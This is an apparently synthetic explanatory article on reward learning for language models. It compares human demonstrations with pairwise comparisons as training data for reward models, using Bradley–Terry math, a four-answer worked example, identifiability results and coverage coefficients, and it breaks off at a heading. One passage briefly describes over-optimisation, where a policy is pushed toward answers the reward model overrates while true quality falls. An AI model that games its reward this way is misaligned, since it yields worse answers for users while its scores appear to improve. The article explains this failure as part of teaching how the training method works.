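# What demonstrations and comparisons each reveal in reward learning for language models

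## Written answers and ranked answers as training data for a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as being helpful, polite or clear. Developers collect human judgments about answers and use them to train a *reward model*, which scores an answer to a prompt. They then train the language model to give answers that score well.

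A *demonstration* is an answer that a person or a stronger model writes as an example of what the developers want. A *comparison* is a judgment about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. In the standard recipe, the demonstrations train the language model directly and only the comparisons train the reward model. Developers divide the data this way more from habit than necessity. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, point out that a reward can be learned from either dataset, and ask why developers use only the comparisons for this.

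### The policy and its demonstrations

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the steps:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

RLHF treats the language model as a *policy*, a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. In RLHF, the whole answer usually counts as a single action. The same prompt can produce different answers because each answer is sampled separately from the distribution.

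Any exact wording of a long answer has a tiny probability. If the policy gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.9, it produces that exact text less than once in a billion draws. An answer that the policy "almost never produces" should therefore mean a kind of answer, such as a correct proof in any wording, rather than a particular string.

A model that has only been pretrained on internet text is also a policy, but it is poor at answering questions. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that responds to a question about the capital of France with more questions, about Germany and then Italy. *Supervised fine-tuning* addresses this by training the policy to give high probability to the demonstrations. The loss is the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the demonstrated answers. Zeng and colleagues show that minimising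 this loss amounts to bringing the policy's distribution as close as possible to the demonstrators' in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

Minimizing the loss on a demonstration raises the probability of its text token by token, for the demonstrator's mistakes as much as the insights. The loss does not compare the demonstration with any other answer.

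### Choosing between two answers

Developers usually collect comparisons using the policy after supervised fine-tuning. They sample two answers to a prompt and ask an annotator which is better. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the prompt asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer drafts a short apology with a new deadline, while the other advises the student to say they were busy and leave the professor to deal with it. The comparison records that the annotator chose the apology.

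Many interfaces also record how strongly the annotator prefers one answer, for instance on a five-point or eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers commonly discard the strength and keep only which answer won. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes another common design, sampling a handful of answers per prompt and labeling every pair, so that four answers yield six comparisons.

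Lambert stresses that the chosen answer in a comparison is often only clearer, safer or less wrong than the other, rather than correct in any absolute sense. The label is still usable even if both answers are false.

### From choices to a score

Turning such choices into a score takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, on which the chance of preferring one answer to another is the logistic function of their reward difference:

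$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A reward gap of 1 between two answers means a 73% chance that a judge prefers the higher-reward one. With a gap of 2, the chance is 88%, and with no gap, either answer is equally likely to be preferred. One way to derive this logistic formula is to assume that a judge perceives each answer's reward with a random error drawn from a Gumbel distribution and picks whichever looks higher. The size of a gap therefore depends on how often judges pick the lower-reward answer. If every judge always picked the same answer, the data would show which answer has the higher reward but not by how much.

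The reward model itself is normally a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number in place of the next token. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

averaged over the comparisons, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. With a gap of 1 in the right direction the loss on a pair is about 0.31. With the same gap in the wrong direction it is about 1.31, so training pushes hardest on the pairs that the reward model has backwards.

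These formulas depend only on differences between rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so comparisons can't reveal the reward's zero point, however many are collected. Because each comparison is between two answers to the *same* prompt, the added constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 4 for an answer to a cooking question and 2 for an answer to a legal question is therefore no evidence that the cooking answer is better. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends checking a reward model by how well it predicts new comparisons, how well its probabilities match real frequencies, and how the trained policy behaves, rather than reading its raw score as an absolute measure of value.

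The Bradley–Terry model is also sometimes wrong because it implies that preferences are transitive. A population's preferences need not be, even if each member's are. Zeng and colleagues construct a case with three people and three answers in which two thirds prefer the first answer to the second, two thirds the second to the third, and two thirds the third to the first. No assignment of scores can reproduce this cycle. Most work accepts the approximation because it gives a simple loss that tends to work, but arguments that assume a single reward behind people's choices depend on that approximation too.

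### Training on the score, with a penalty for drift

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy by reinforcement learning. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The objective has a second term:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

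Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the policy at the start of this stage, usually the supervised fine-tuned one, and the second term is the *drift penalty*, weighted by $\beta$. The penalty grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that were unlikely under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Developers need it because the reward model only approximates human judgment. Without it, training tends to push the policy towards answers that the reward model scores too highly. This leads to *over-optimisation*, where true quality falls while the learned score keeps rising.

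The objective has an exact solution, which makes its effect easy to see:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A constant added to all the rewards for a prompt cancels here as well, so the missing zero point does no harm. Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends on its reward. If $\beta = 0.5$ and two answers start out equally likely, one with a reward 1 higher ends up about seven times as likely as the other. If the better answer starts out a million times less likely than the other, its reward must be about 6.9 higher for the two to end up equally likely. Under Bradley–Terry, a gap that large corresponds to judges preferring the better answer 999 times in 1,000. A smaller $\beta$ reduces the required gap proportionally. Whatever the value of $\beta$, though, reinforcement learning scores only the answers it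 samples, so in practice an answer too rare to be sampled gets no score.

Several studies of comparisons use direct preference optimisation (DPO) in place of the two-step procedure. DPO rearranges the same exact solution so that the policy's probabilities, relative to their starting values, serve as the reward. The same human (or machine) comparisons then train the policy directly, without a separate reward model.

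### Who writes, who chooses, and whose answers they see

Human annotators wrote the demonstrations for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose three-stage recipe became a template for later work. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) counts roughly 13,000 of these demonstrations. Lambert gives 33,000 prompts for the comparisons and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. In 2024, the Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3, an open model with a fully published recipe, on about a million demonstrations and about a million compared pairs. Other language models, including GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1, generated most of its demonstrations.

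According to Lambert, model-written answers have largely replaced human-written ones as demonstrations, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems, because a strong model now writes better answers than most people can supply in quantity. The "demonstrator" is therefore often a stronger model, so a claim that a model surpasses its demonstrator may be comparing it with another model rather than a person.

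The question is less settled for comparisons. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a language model's judgment costs less than a cent. He describes human labels as noisy but not very biased, and machine labels as the reverse. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared the two at equal dollar budgets by training several families of models on each. Models trained on machine-generated comparisons reached high win rates for as little as $200 to $400. Those trained on human comparisons caught up on helpfulness only at budgets about a hundred times larger, and did not catch up on summarisation at any budget tried. One widely used human dataset also produced markedly worse results than another, so some of the gap may come from particular datasets rather than from human judgment itself. According to Lambert, leading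 laboratories still treat their human comparisons as a competitive advantage, and outsiders do not know what mixture of human and machine comparisons they use.

The people who choose between answers are mostly paid annotators, whom developers hire through specialist vendors. In the public MultiPref dataset, for example, 227 annotators judged 10,461 pairs, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). Each pair received two judgments from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. Four judgments per pair is more than usual, so *ResponseRank* kept one at random for training to imitate the usual practice.

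The source of the compared answers also matters. An *on-policy sample* is an answer drawn from the current version of the policy. In *AERO* (2026), for example, each round of training begins by drawing 20 answers per prompt from the latest policy, and the comparisons use answers from that set. Practitioners often use "on-policy" more loosely, for answers from a recent checkpoint or a closely related model. Lambert reports that comparisons of this sort matter a good deal for RLHF, because models differ in phrasing and a reward model is most reliable on text like its training text. He adds that there is little evidence that they are strictly necessary.

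*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) models the general case, in which both answers are drawn independently from a "behaviour policy" that may be an already deployed model rather than the one in training. The rejected answer can also come from an earlier checkpoint, a generator built to produce bad answers, or a person. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), the answers came from a pool of 30 models. Cutting the pool to the 15 largest hurt the result substantially, while a pool of the five largest and five smallest did about as well as all 30. Annotators, or the models standing in for them, need visible differences in quality to choose between answers. But if every rejected answer is plainly bad, the reward model learns only coarse distinctions.

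Demonstrations face no such constraint. Their authors can write whatever they like, whether or not the policy would ever have produced it.

### Two claims about what each source adds

The usual argument for demonstrations is that they include answers the policy does not sample. Comparisons among on-policy samples include only answers the policy has sampled, so their *coverage*, meaning how well the answers in a dataset represent those a good policy would give, can be poor where the policy is weak.

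The usual argument for comparisons is that they can help a model surpass its demonstrators. Lambert notes that both people and language models find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, so an annotator can reward an answer better than any they could write. Zeng and colleagues similarly report that models with supervised fine-tuning alone do worse than models that go on to a reward model and reinforcement learning, partly because the later stages explore good answers beyond those in the demonstrations. The observation is well attested, but it is weak evidence for this explanation. The better models also had more data and more training, and the difference in performance alone does not separate those effects from the effect of using a different kind of data.

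Both claims could be true today but stop being true later. As a policy improves, it may begin to sample answers that once had to come from a demonstrator, and enough demonstrations might determine the reward so well that comparisons add nothing. Two sources are *complementary* when each determines something about the reward that more data from the other would not. A source is *redundant* when, given enough data from the other source, it no longer changes the learned reward on the answers that matter. A source that only shifted all the scores for a prompt by the same amount would also be redundant, because only differences in reward have any effect.

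These definitions are stricter than common usage. Zeng and colleagues call learning from demonstrations and learning from comparisons complementary because pipelines with both tend to perform better, and they add that demonstrations typically cost more to collect. But a mixed dataset can be the better choice on price alone. If $1,000 of comparisons were as useful as $5,000 of demonstrations, a sensible developer would buy comparisons, even though the two sources might carry exactly the same information about the reward.

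## What one demonstration and one comparison say about the reward

Demonstrations are written answers and comparisons are choices between two answers, which makes it hard to judge whether they carry the same information. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes both in the same terms. The paper is about robots, which people teach by demonstrating a movement, comparing two movements, pushing the robot's arm or switching it off. It treats each of these as a *reward-rational choice*, in which the person has a set of options, the *choice set*, and picks one that is good, though not always the best, according to a reward that the robot cannot see. The same description works for text, with answers in place of movements.

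### Choosing between two answers and choosing among all of them

When a person picks answer $y$ from a choice set $C$, the model gives that choice the probability

$$P(y \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\lambda r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y' \in C} e^{\lambda r(x,y')}}$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how reliably the person picks high-reward answers. At $\lambda = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\lambda$ grows they come closer to always picking the best answer. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by imagining a person who accepts answers that fall short of the best reward by a fixed amount on average, and whose choices are otherwise as random as possible. A larger shortfall means a lower $\lambda$.

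In a comparison, the choice set is the two answers that the annotator saw:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid r) = \frac{e^{\lambda r(x,y_1)}}{e^{\lambda r(x,y_1)} + e^{\lambda r(x,y_2)}}$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is the Bradley–Terry model. In a demonstration, nobody shows the writer any options, so the model takes the choice set to be every possible answer, $\mathcal{Y}$:

$$P(y_D \mid r) = \frac{e^{\lambda r(x,y_D)}}{\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} e^{\lambda r(x,y')}}$$

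The two formulas differ only in the denominator, which covers the chosen answer and one alternative for a comparison, but every possible answer for a demonstration, including those the writer never thought of. Training on a demonstration therefore raises the reward of the written answer and lowers the reward of all others, especially those the current reward model scores highly. Demonstrations only ever lower the reward of an answer that nobody writes.

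Nobody can compute this sum directly, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{1000}$ answers of 200 tokens. Robotics researchers use approximations, such as estimating the sum from a sample of options. Supervised fine-tuning avoids the problem because a language model's probabilities add up to one at every token, and therefore over whole answers. Its loss, $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, is the negative logarithm of the demonstration formula if $\lambda r$ equals $\log \pi$ up to a constant. In this sense, a fine-tuned policy already contains a reward fitted to the demonstrations.

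Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. The unknown reward depends on whether the robot avoids the rug, whether it gets the rug dirty, and whether it reaches its goal. Comparing a path across the rug with one around it rules out rewards under which walking on the rug is good. It doesn't show whether the goal matters, because both paths end there. A demonstration of the path around the rug also gives evidence about whether the goal matters, because the person could have shown a path that never reached it but didn't. The demonstration therefore rules out more rewards than the comparison does.

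All of this extra information depends on an assumption about what else the person could have shown. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that because nobody observes a demonstration's choice set, the learner may assume the wrong one and infer a worse reward.

### Four answers, fitted twice

Suppose a prompt has only four possible kinds of answer, *a* to *d*, with true rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The policy mostly produces *a* and *b*. The human writer usually produces *c* and never *d*.

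| Answer | True reward | Policy's probability | Writer's probability | Reward fitted to 100 demonstrations | Reward fitted to 200 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| *b* | 1 | 0.279 | 0.30 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| *c* | 2 | 0.001 | 0.60 | 1.8 | any value |
| *d* | 3 | 0.02 | 0 | minus infinity | 2.3 |

Both fits set the reward of *a* to 0, since only differences matter, and both use $\lambda = 1$.

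If the 100 demonstrations match the writer's exact proportions, there are 10 of *a*, 30 of *b* and 60 of *c*. The best-fitting reward gap between two answers is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their counts. For *b* over *a* it is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$, and for *c* over *a* it is $\ln 6 \approx 1.8$, both close to the truth. The count for *d* is zero, so its best-fitting reward is minus infinity. A common remedy for zero counts is to add half an observation to each count, which puts *d* at about −3.0. With 1,000 demonstrations in the same proportions, the same remedy gives −5.3, so more data makes the error larger.

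For the comparisons, suppose we draw two answers from the policy 200 times, and each time a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model on the true rewards picks the better one. On average, about 114 of the pairs contain the same kind of answer twice and give no evidence about the four rewards. Another 78 set *a* against *b*, 6 set *a* against *d*, and 2 set *b* against *d*. The expected number of pairs that set *c* against another kind of answer is 0.4, and two times in three there are none. If there are none, *b* beats *a* 57 times out of 78, and *d* wins seven of its eight contests, then the fit puts *b* at 1.0 (standard error 0.25) and *d* at 2.3 (standard error 1.1).

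The demonstrations rank *d* last because nobody wrote it. The comparisons rank *d* above *a* and *b*, but any value for *c* fits the comparisons equally well. A real reward model would still score *c*, because it is a neural network that accepts any text as input, but the score would depend on how *c* resembles the answers the judge saw.

Jeon and colleagues combine the datasets by multiplying the probabilities of all the observed choices, assuming that each choice depends only on the reward. Here this gives rewards of 0, 1.1, 1.9 and −0.6. The best answer still gets the lowest reward, even though it won seven of its eight comparisons, because the 100 demonstrations outweigh them.

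### Not wanted, or not able to write

The demonstration formula gives the wrong reward for *d* because it assumes the writer could have written *d*. If that were true, a writer with the true rewards and $\lambda = 1$ would write *d* 64% of the time, and the chance of *d* never appearing in 100 demonstrations would be less than one in $10^{44}$. Under the formula's assumption, the absence of *d* is therefore overwhelming evidence that *d* has a low reward.

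If *d* is removed from the writer's choice set and nothing else changes, the model with the true rewards predicts that the writer will produce *a*, *b* and *c* 9%, 24% and 67% of the time, close to the actual 10%, 30% and 60%. The demonstrations no longer provide evidence about *d*. Combining them with the 200 comparisons gives rewards of 0, 1.0, 1.7 and 2.3, in the right order. The order of *c* and *d* is still uncertain, because the judge saw *d* only eight times and never alongside *c*.

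The demonstrations cannot show which choice set is correct, however many there are, because a writer who could write *d* but thinks it terrible produces the same answers as a writer who would love to write *d* but can't. A comparison can separate the two cases, because a judge can recognise that *d* is good without being able to write it.

The problem is familiar in robotics. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, point out that some people cannot perform a task well because they lack the precision or timing, or have a physical limitation. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, asked 15 people to steer a robot arm from a keyboard, and many struggled. A learner that assumes these people could have moved the arm any way they liked will treat their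 clumsiness as a preference.

People's habits can also differ from what they want. Bıyık and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people prefer an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. These drivers could presumably have driven timidly, so assuming a smaller choice set would not correct for the difference. The reward a person acts on may differ from the one they use to choose a machine's behavior.

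One cautious option is to assume less about the choice set. Jeon and colleagues suggest treating a person's improvement to a robot's movement as a choice between the improved movement and the original. If we treat text the same way, an annotator's rewrite of the policy's answer *a* into *c* is evidence that *c* is better than *a*, but it is not evidence about *d*. This avoids the false conclusion about *d* but gives up the evidence that *c* is better than *b*.

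### Counting the bits

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it can provide at most one bit of information, as Bıyık and colleagues note. Usually it provides less. They write the information that a choice $q$ gives about the reward as a difference between two uncertainties:

$$I(r; q) = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_r\big[H(q \mid r)\big]$$

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about which answer the judge will pick. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the reward, because judges are noisy. If the two answers are identical, the learner couldn't predict the choice even if it knew the reward. Both terms are then one bit, so their difference, the information gained, is zero.

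Suppose the learner knows that two answers differ in reward by 1 but has no idea which is better. Under Bradley–Terry, the judge picks the better one 73% of the time, so the choice provides about 0.16 bits of information. With a gap of 3, it provides about 0.72 bits. A close call is therefore a poor use of an annotator's time. In an example from Bıyık and colleagues, a car's owner has to choose between merging at 24.9 and 25.1 miles per hour. A reliable answer would halve the range of possible speeds, but the owner can't tell the two speeds apart.

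Demonstrations appear to contain far more information than comparisons. If an answer has probability 0.001 under the policy, as *c* does, someone who knew the policy would need $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits to specify that the writer gave it. The average over everything the writer in the example produces is 6.6 bits. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) explains the difference by noting that the learner observes the person's action at every step of a demonstration, but a comparison shows only which of two results the person preferred.

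But these 10 bits measure how surprising the answer is to the policy, not how much anyone learns about the reward. A demonstration cannot give more information about the reward than there was uncertainty about what the writer would write. With four possible answers, that is at most 2 bits, however surprising *c* was.

Real answers come in far more than four versions, so this ceiling is much higher, but much of the information is about style. Suppose a writer can phrase *c* in two equally good ways and out of habit uses one nine times out of ten. Fitting rewards to the exact wordings gives the habitual one a reward higher by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, which is more than the true gap between *a* and *c*. A judge who thinks the two wordings equally good would pick each half the time, so the gap fitted to the judge's comparisons would be zero.

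The 10 bits in a demonstration of *c* don't determine how many comparisons it is worth, because the text's probability under the policy doesn't show what share of those bits is about quality. If all 10 were, matching them would take at least ten comparisons, and many more at 0.16 bits each. If most are about phrasing, a few well-chosen comparisons might provide more information about the reward.

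### What unlimited data would settle

With finite data, part of the difference between demonstrations and comparisons is only how fast they provide information. Imagining an unlimited supply of each helps show whether one can reveal something the other never could.

A reward is *identifiable* from a source of data if unlimited data from that source leaves only one possible reward. Usually it is only partially identifiable, because several rewards would produce exactly the same data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out which changes to the reward would leave the data unchanged, for many kinds of data.

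They study tasks with many steps, so their theorems allow for moving reward from one step to another. Treating a whole answer as a single action makes the result much simpler. For demonstrations, taking logarithms in the choice formula gives

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \frac{1}{\lambda_D} \ln \frac{P(y_1 \mid x)}{P(y_2 \mid x)}$$

and for comparisons it gives

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \frac{1}{\lambda_C} \ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)}{P(y_2 \succ y_1 \mid x)}$$

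where $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_C$ are the reliability of the writers and the judges. Unlimited data would reveal all the probabilities on the right, so either source would reveal every gap in reward between answers to the same prompt. The only thing missing is the constant for each prompt, which has no effect on training. Under these assumptions both sources recover the same reward, and with enough of one the other is redundant.

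In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) restate the result that the full set of choice probabilities from comparisons determines the return, meaning the total reward of a sequence, up to an additive constant. The logistic function never gives the same output for two different inputs, so each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return. They add that this holds only if the judges see everything that matters. If judges see only part of what happened, some ambiguity can remain even with unlimited data and a learner that knows exactly what the judges believe about the rest.

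The equivalence of the two sources needs several further conditions:

- Writers and judges have the same reward in mind.
- Their mistakes follow the assumed formula, with a known $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is unknown, neither source can separate a large gap in reward from a reliable person.
- Writers have some chance of producing every answer.
- The comparisons connect all the answers, though not every pair has to appear. Comparing *a* with *c* and *c* with *d* also reveals the gap between *a* and *d*.

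In the four-answer example, only the comparisons meet their condition. The policy gives every answer some probability, so unlimited comparisons would recover the true rewards of all four, even though a pair with *c* and a different answer turns up only about once in 500 draws. Unlimited demonstrations would never correct the reward of *d*. With unlimited data, then, the only advantage of demonstrations on *c* is speed, while the advantage of comparisons on *d* is permanent. This result is odd given the usual argument for demonstrations, and it depends on taking "unlimited" literally. If the policy produced *c* once in a trillion draws, the mathematics would be the same, but no developer would ever see the answer.

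The equivalence also depends on people making mistakes. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones, because judges who never err reveal only the order of the answers. A perfect writer with no restrictions would reveal even less, because they would write *d* every time and give no evidence about how *a*, *b* and *c* compare.

This ambiguity doesn't matter if the goal is to produce the best answer to the same prompt, because knowing which answer is best is enough. Under the drift penalty, the size of each gap matters too.

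Skalse and colleagues also prove that if each of two sources can distinguish some rewards that the other can't, the two together leave strictly less ambiguity than either alone, which is close to the definition of complementary sources. However, they add that most sources seem to have similar kinds of ambiguity within a fixed environment, and the calculation above agrees with this for text. The reason to use both sources must therefore be that data is limited or that people don't behave as the model assumes. Skalse and colleagues leave both issues to future work, and note that human demonstrations rarely fit the assumed formula.

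### How far a ranking narrows the possibilities

If people made no mistakes, each piece of feedback would rule out some rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the remaining rewards the *feasible set*. When several pieces of feedback are combined, only the rewards that satisfy all of them remain, so adding feedback can shrink the feasible set but never enlarge it.

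Brown, Goo and Niekum use this approach to argue for rankings rather than demonstrations. Their paper is mainly about an algorithm for outperforming a demonstrator, but it begins with results on reward ambiguity. Proposition 1 is that a reward can explain an expert's behaviour perfectly and still miss large differences between the alternatives. They prove it with a three-action task in which the expert takes the best action and the other two differ enormously in true reward. A learned reward of 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the other two explains the expert's behaviour completely, but a ranking of all three outcomes rules this reward out.

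Even a perfect demonstration of *c* doesn't show whether *a* or *b* is better. A learner that only ever has to repeat the expert's action doesn't need to know this, but if circumstances change and that action no longer leads to the same outcome, the learner has no basis for choosing a fallback. A language model has this problem from the start. If its policy produces *c* once in a thousand draws, it will spend much of its training choosing between *a* and *b*.

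Brown and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r = w^\top \phi$, where the weight vector $w$ has length at most 1. Learning that one option beats another confines $w$ to a half-space, one side of a plane through the origin. They define *reward ambiguity* as the volume of weight vectors that satisfy all the constraints. They prove in Proposition 2 that a complete ranking of the policies leaves no more ambiguity than knowing which policy is optimal, because a complete ranking includes the fact that the top policy beats all the others, and further constraints cannot increase the volume.

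The four answers show how large the difference can be. If each answer has its own weight, all 24 possible orderings take up equal shares of the volume. Knowing that *d* is best leaves 6 orderings, or a quarter of the volume, while knowing the full ranking leaves one. But this is hardly a fair way to compare the sources, because the ranking contains everything in the demonstration and more. A judge would also need at least five comparisons to be sure of the ranking, since four yes-or-no results can distinguish at most 16 orderings.

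Corollary 1 gives the number of comparisons needed to reduce the ambiguity by $x$ per cent:

$$k = \log_2\left(\frac{1}{1 - x/100}\right)$$

Each comparison halves the remaining volume, which is the one-bit ceiling in another form. Seven comparisons remove 99% of the original volume, and ten remove 99.9%. The result assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that the half-spaces are random. The derivation also uses approximations, including that the number of possible constraints is very large and that the set of correct rewards is small. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that sampling random constraints on the true reward is infeasible in practice.

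On-policy samples are far from random in this sense. In the example, the 78 comparisons of *a* with *b* all concern the same constraint. Even if the learner treats the majority result for each kind of pair as certain, the 200 comparisons establish only that *a* is worse than *b* and *b* is worse than *d*. Since *c* could go anywhere, 4 of the 24 orderings remain, or one sixth. By the formula, three random comparisons would have left a smaller fraction.

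A smaller feasible set isn't necessarily better, either. If the learner is certain that the writer's favourite answer is the best, it keeps only the 6 orderings with *c* on top. It would keep just as many if it learned that *d* is best, but these 6 don't include the true ordering. One of Lazzati and Metelli's examples is a weaker assumption, that the demonstrator's average reward is within some distance $t$ of the best possible. The writer here averages 1.5 and the best answer has a reward of 3, so the assumption is true for any $t$ of at least 1.5. With $t$ at 1.5, the demonstrations are compatible with *d* coming first.

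### Which to collect first

Many pipelines use demonstrations before comparisons, and Bıyık and colleagues give a theoretical argument for this order. Their robot starts with demonstrations, which give it a rough belief about the reward. It then shows the person pairs of movements to compare, choosing each pair to be as informative as possible given its current belief. They prove that this order provides at least as much information as asking for comparisons first and collecting demonstrations afterwards.

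The proof compares the two totals. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it arrives, because what the person demonstrates doesn't depend on what the robot has learned. The robot chooses its questions based on what it has learned, so if it has already seen the demonstrations, it can avoid asking about things they have settled. This step is clear for a single question but less secure for a series, because the robot looks only one question ahead. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that choosing questions this way isn't guaranteed to find the best series.

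The argument depends on the robot choosing its questions. If someone fixes the pairs in advance, the order of demonstrations and comparisons doesn't affect what the learner can infer, because multiplying the same probabilities in a different order gives the same result. The theorem is therefore weak justification for starting with demonstrations when a pipeline compares random samples. There may still be a separate good reason to start with them, since demonstrations change which answers the policy samples.

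Bıyık and colleagues tested the effect of order in simulations of four tasks, including driving and throwing an object into a basket, with one error-free demonstration and 15 questions. Using the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better. They used a single demonstration because the difference became very small with more of them.

Having a demonstration at all mattered much more. In a separate experiment, one demonstration and 10 questions recovered the reward about as well as 30 questions alone in a driving task, 35 in a lunar landing task and 20 in a robot arm task, so the demonstration replaced roughly 10 to 25 questions. Adding more demonstrations helped less consistently. Three were clearly better than one for lunar landing, helped only early on in driving, and were worse than one for the robot arm, though still better than none. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this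 to lower-quality demonstrations, because the arm is harder to demonstrate well. The extra demonstrations made the learner more confident in a reward further from the true one, as in the case of *d*.

Their study with 15 people had similar results. Each person trained a real robot arm twice, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 questions. Participants judged that the robot did the task better after the mixed training, and said they would rather use that method again. In many cases the robot trained on demonstrations alone did not try to reach its goal, because it had learned to put too much weight on avoiding an obstacle. Participants did not find the mixed method easier, though, and several complained that each question took about 45 seconds to generate.

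Jeon and colleagues found the same order using a different method. They let the learner choose which kind of feedback to request at each step. In the environments they tested, demonstrations provided the most information at first, and comparisons became more useful later.

All of these experiments used simple rewards. In the tasks of Bıyık and colleagues, the reward had between three and six features, which the researchers chose in advance, so the learner only had to find a few weights. A reward model for text has to learn the features as well. Demonstrations will probably still be useful early and comparisons later, but the ratio of 10 to 25 questions per demonstration is unlikely to hold for text.

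## What comparisons miss when the policy rarely samples an answer

The robots in those experiments could query people about any pair of movements. A reward model for text usually learns from a fixed dataset that developers collect before training begins. Judges never rank an answer that nobody sampled, so the model's score for that answer is only an extrapolation from the answers they did rank.

### How many samples a rare answer takes

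In the four-answer example, the policy produces *c* with probability 0.001. The 200 comparisons use 400 sampled answers, and the chance that none of them is *c* is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{400} \approx 0.67$$

Developers need about 3,000 samples, or 1,500 comparisons, for a 95% chance of seeing *c* at least once. In general, seeing an answer with a small probability $p$ takes about $3/p$ samples at the same 95% chance, because $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$. If the policy gives an answer once in a million draws, developers need about three million samples.

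One comparison involving *c* reveals little about its reward, since it provides at most one bit. If the rewards of the other three answers are already known, reducing the standard error for *c* to 0.5 takes about 30 comparisons between *c* and another answer. Only one comparison in 500 is of this kind, so about 15,000 comparisons are needed in total. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per human comparison, this would cost at least $15,000 for a single prompt.

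In practice, developers collect a few answers for each of many thousands of prompts, and the reward model has to apply what it learns from one prompt to others. Suppose *c* is a kind of answer that makes up one in a thousand answers across all prompts, such as an answer that points out a mistake in the question. A dataset with two answers to each of 10,000 prompts would contain about 20 of them, which help only if the reward model treats them as the same kind of answer.

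### The coverage coefficient

Theorists measure how badly a dataset represents a good policy with a *coverage coefficient*. The simplest version is the largest ratio between the good policy's probability of an answer and the dataset's:

$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the good policy and $\mu$ is the distribution of answers in the dataset. A coefficient of 1 means the two distributions are the same. A large coefficient means the good policy gives some answer far more often than that answer appears in the dataset.

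Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, use the average of the ratio over the good policy's own answers instead of the largest value. An answer that the good policy hardly ever gives then has little effect, however rare it is in the data. For the four-answer example, with the dataset drawn from the original policy, the two versions give:

| Good policy | Largest ratio | Average ratio |
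|---|---|---|
| Always gives *c* | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Human writer | 600 | 360 |
| Always gives *d* | 50 | 50 |
| Best policy under a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.5$ | 37 | 28 |

The policy in the last row gives *d* 74% of the time and *c* only 0.5%. Because *c* starts out rare, the drift penalty keeps it rare even when the reward is exactly right. The dataset therefore covers this policy fairly well, but only because the policy almost never gives *c*.

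### What a guarantee for a fixed dataset promises

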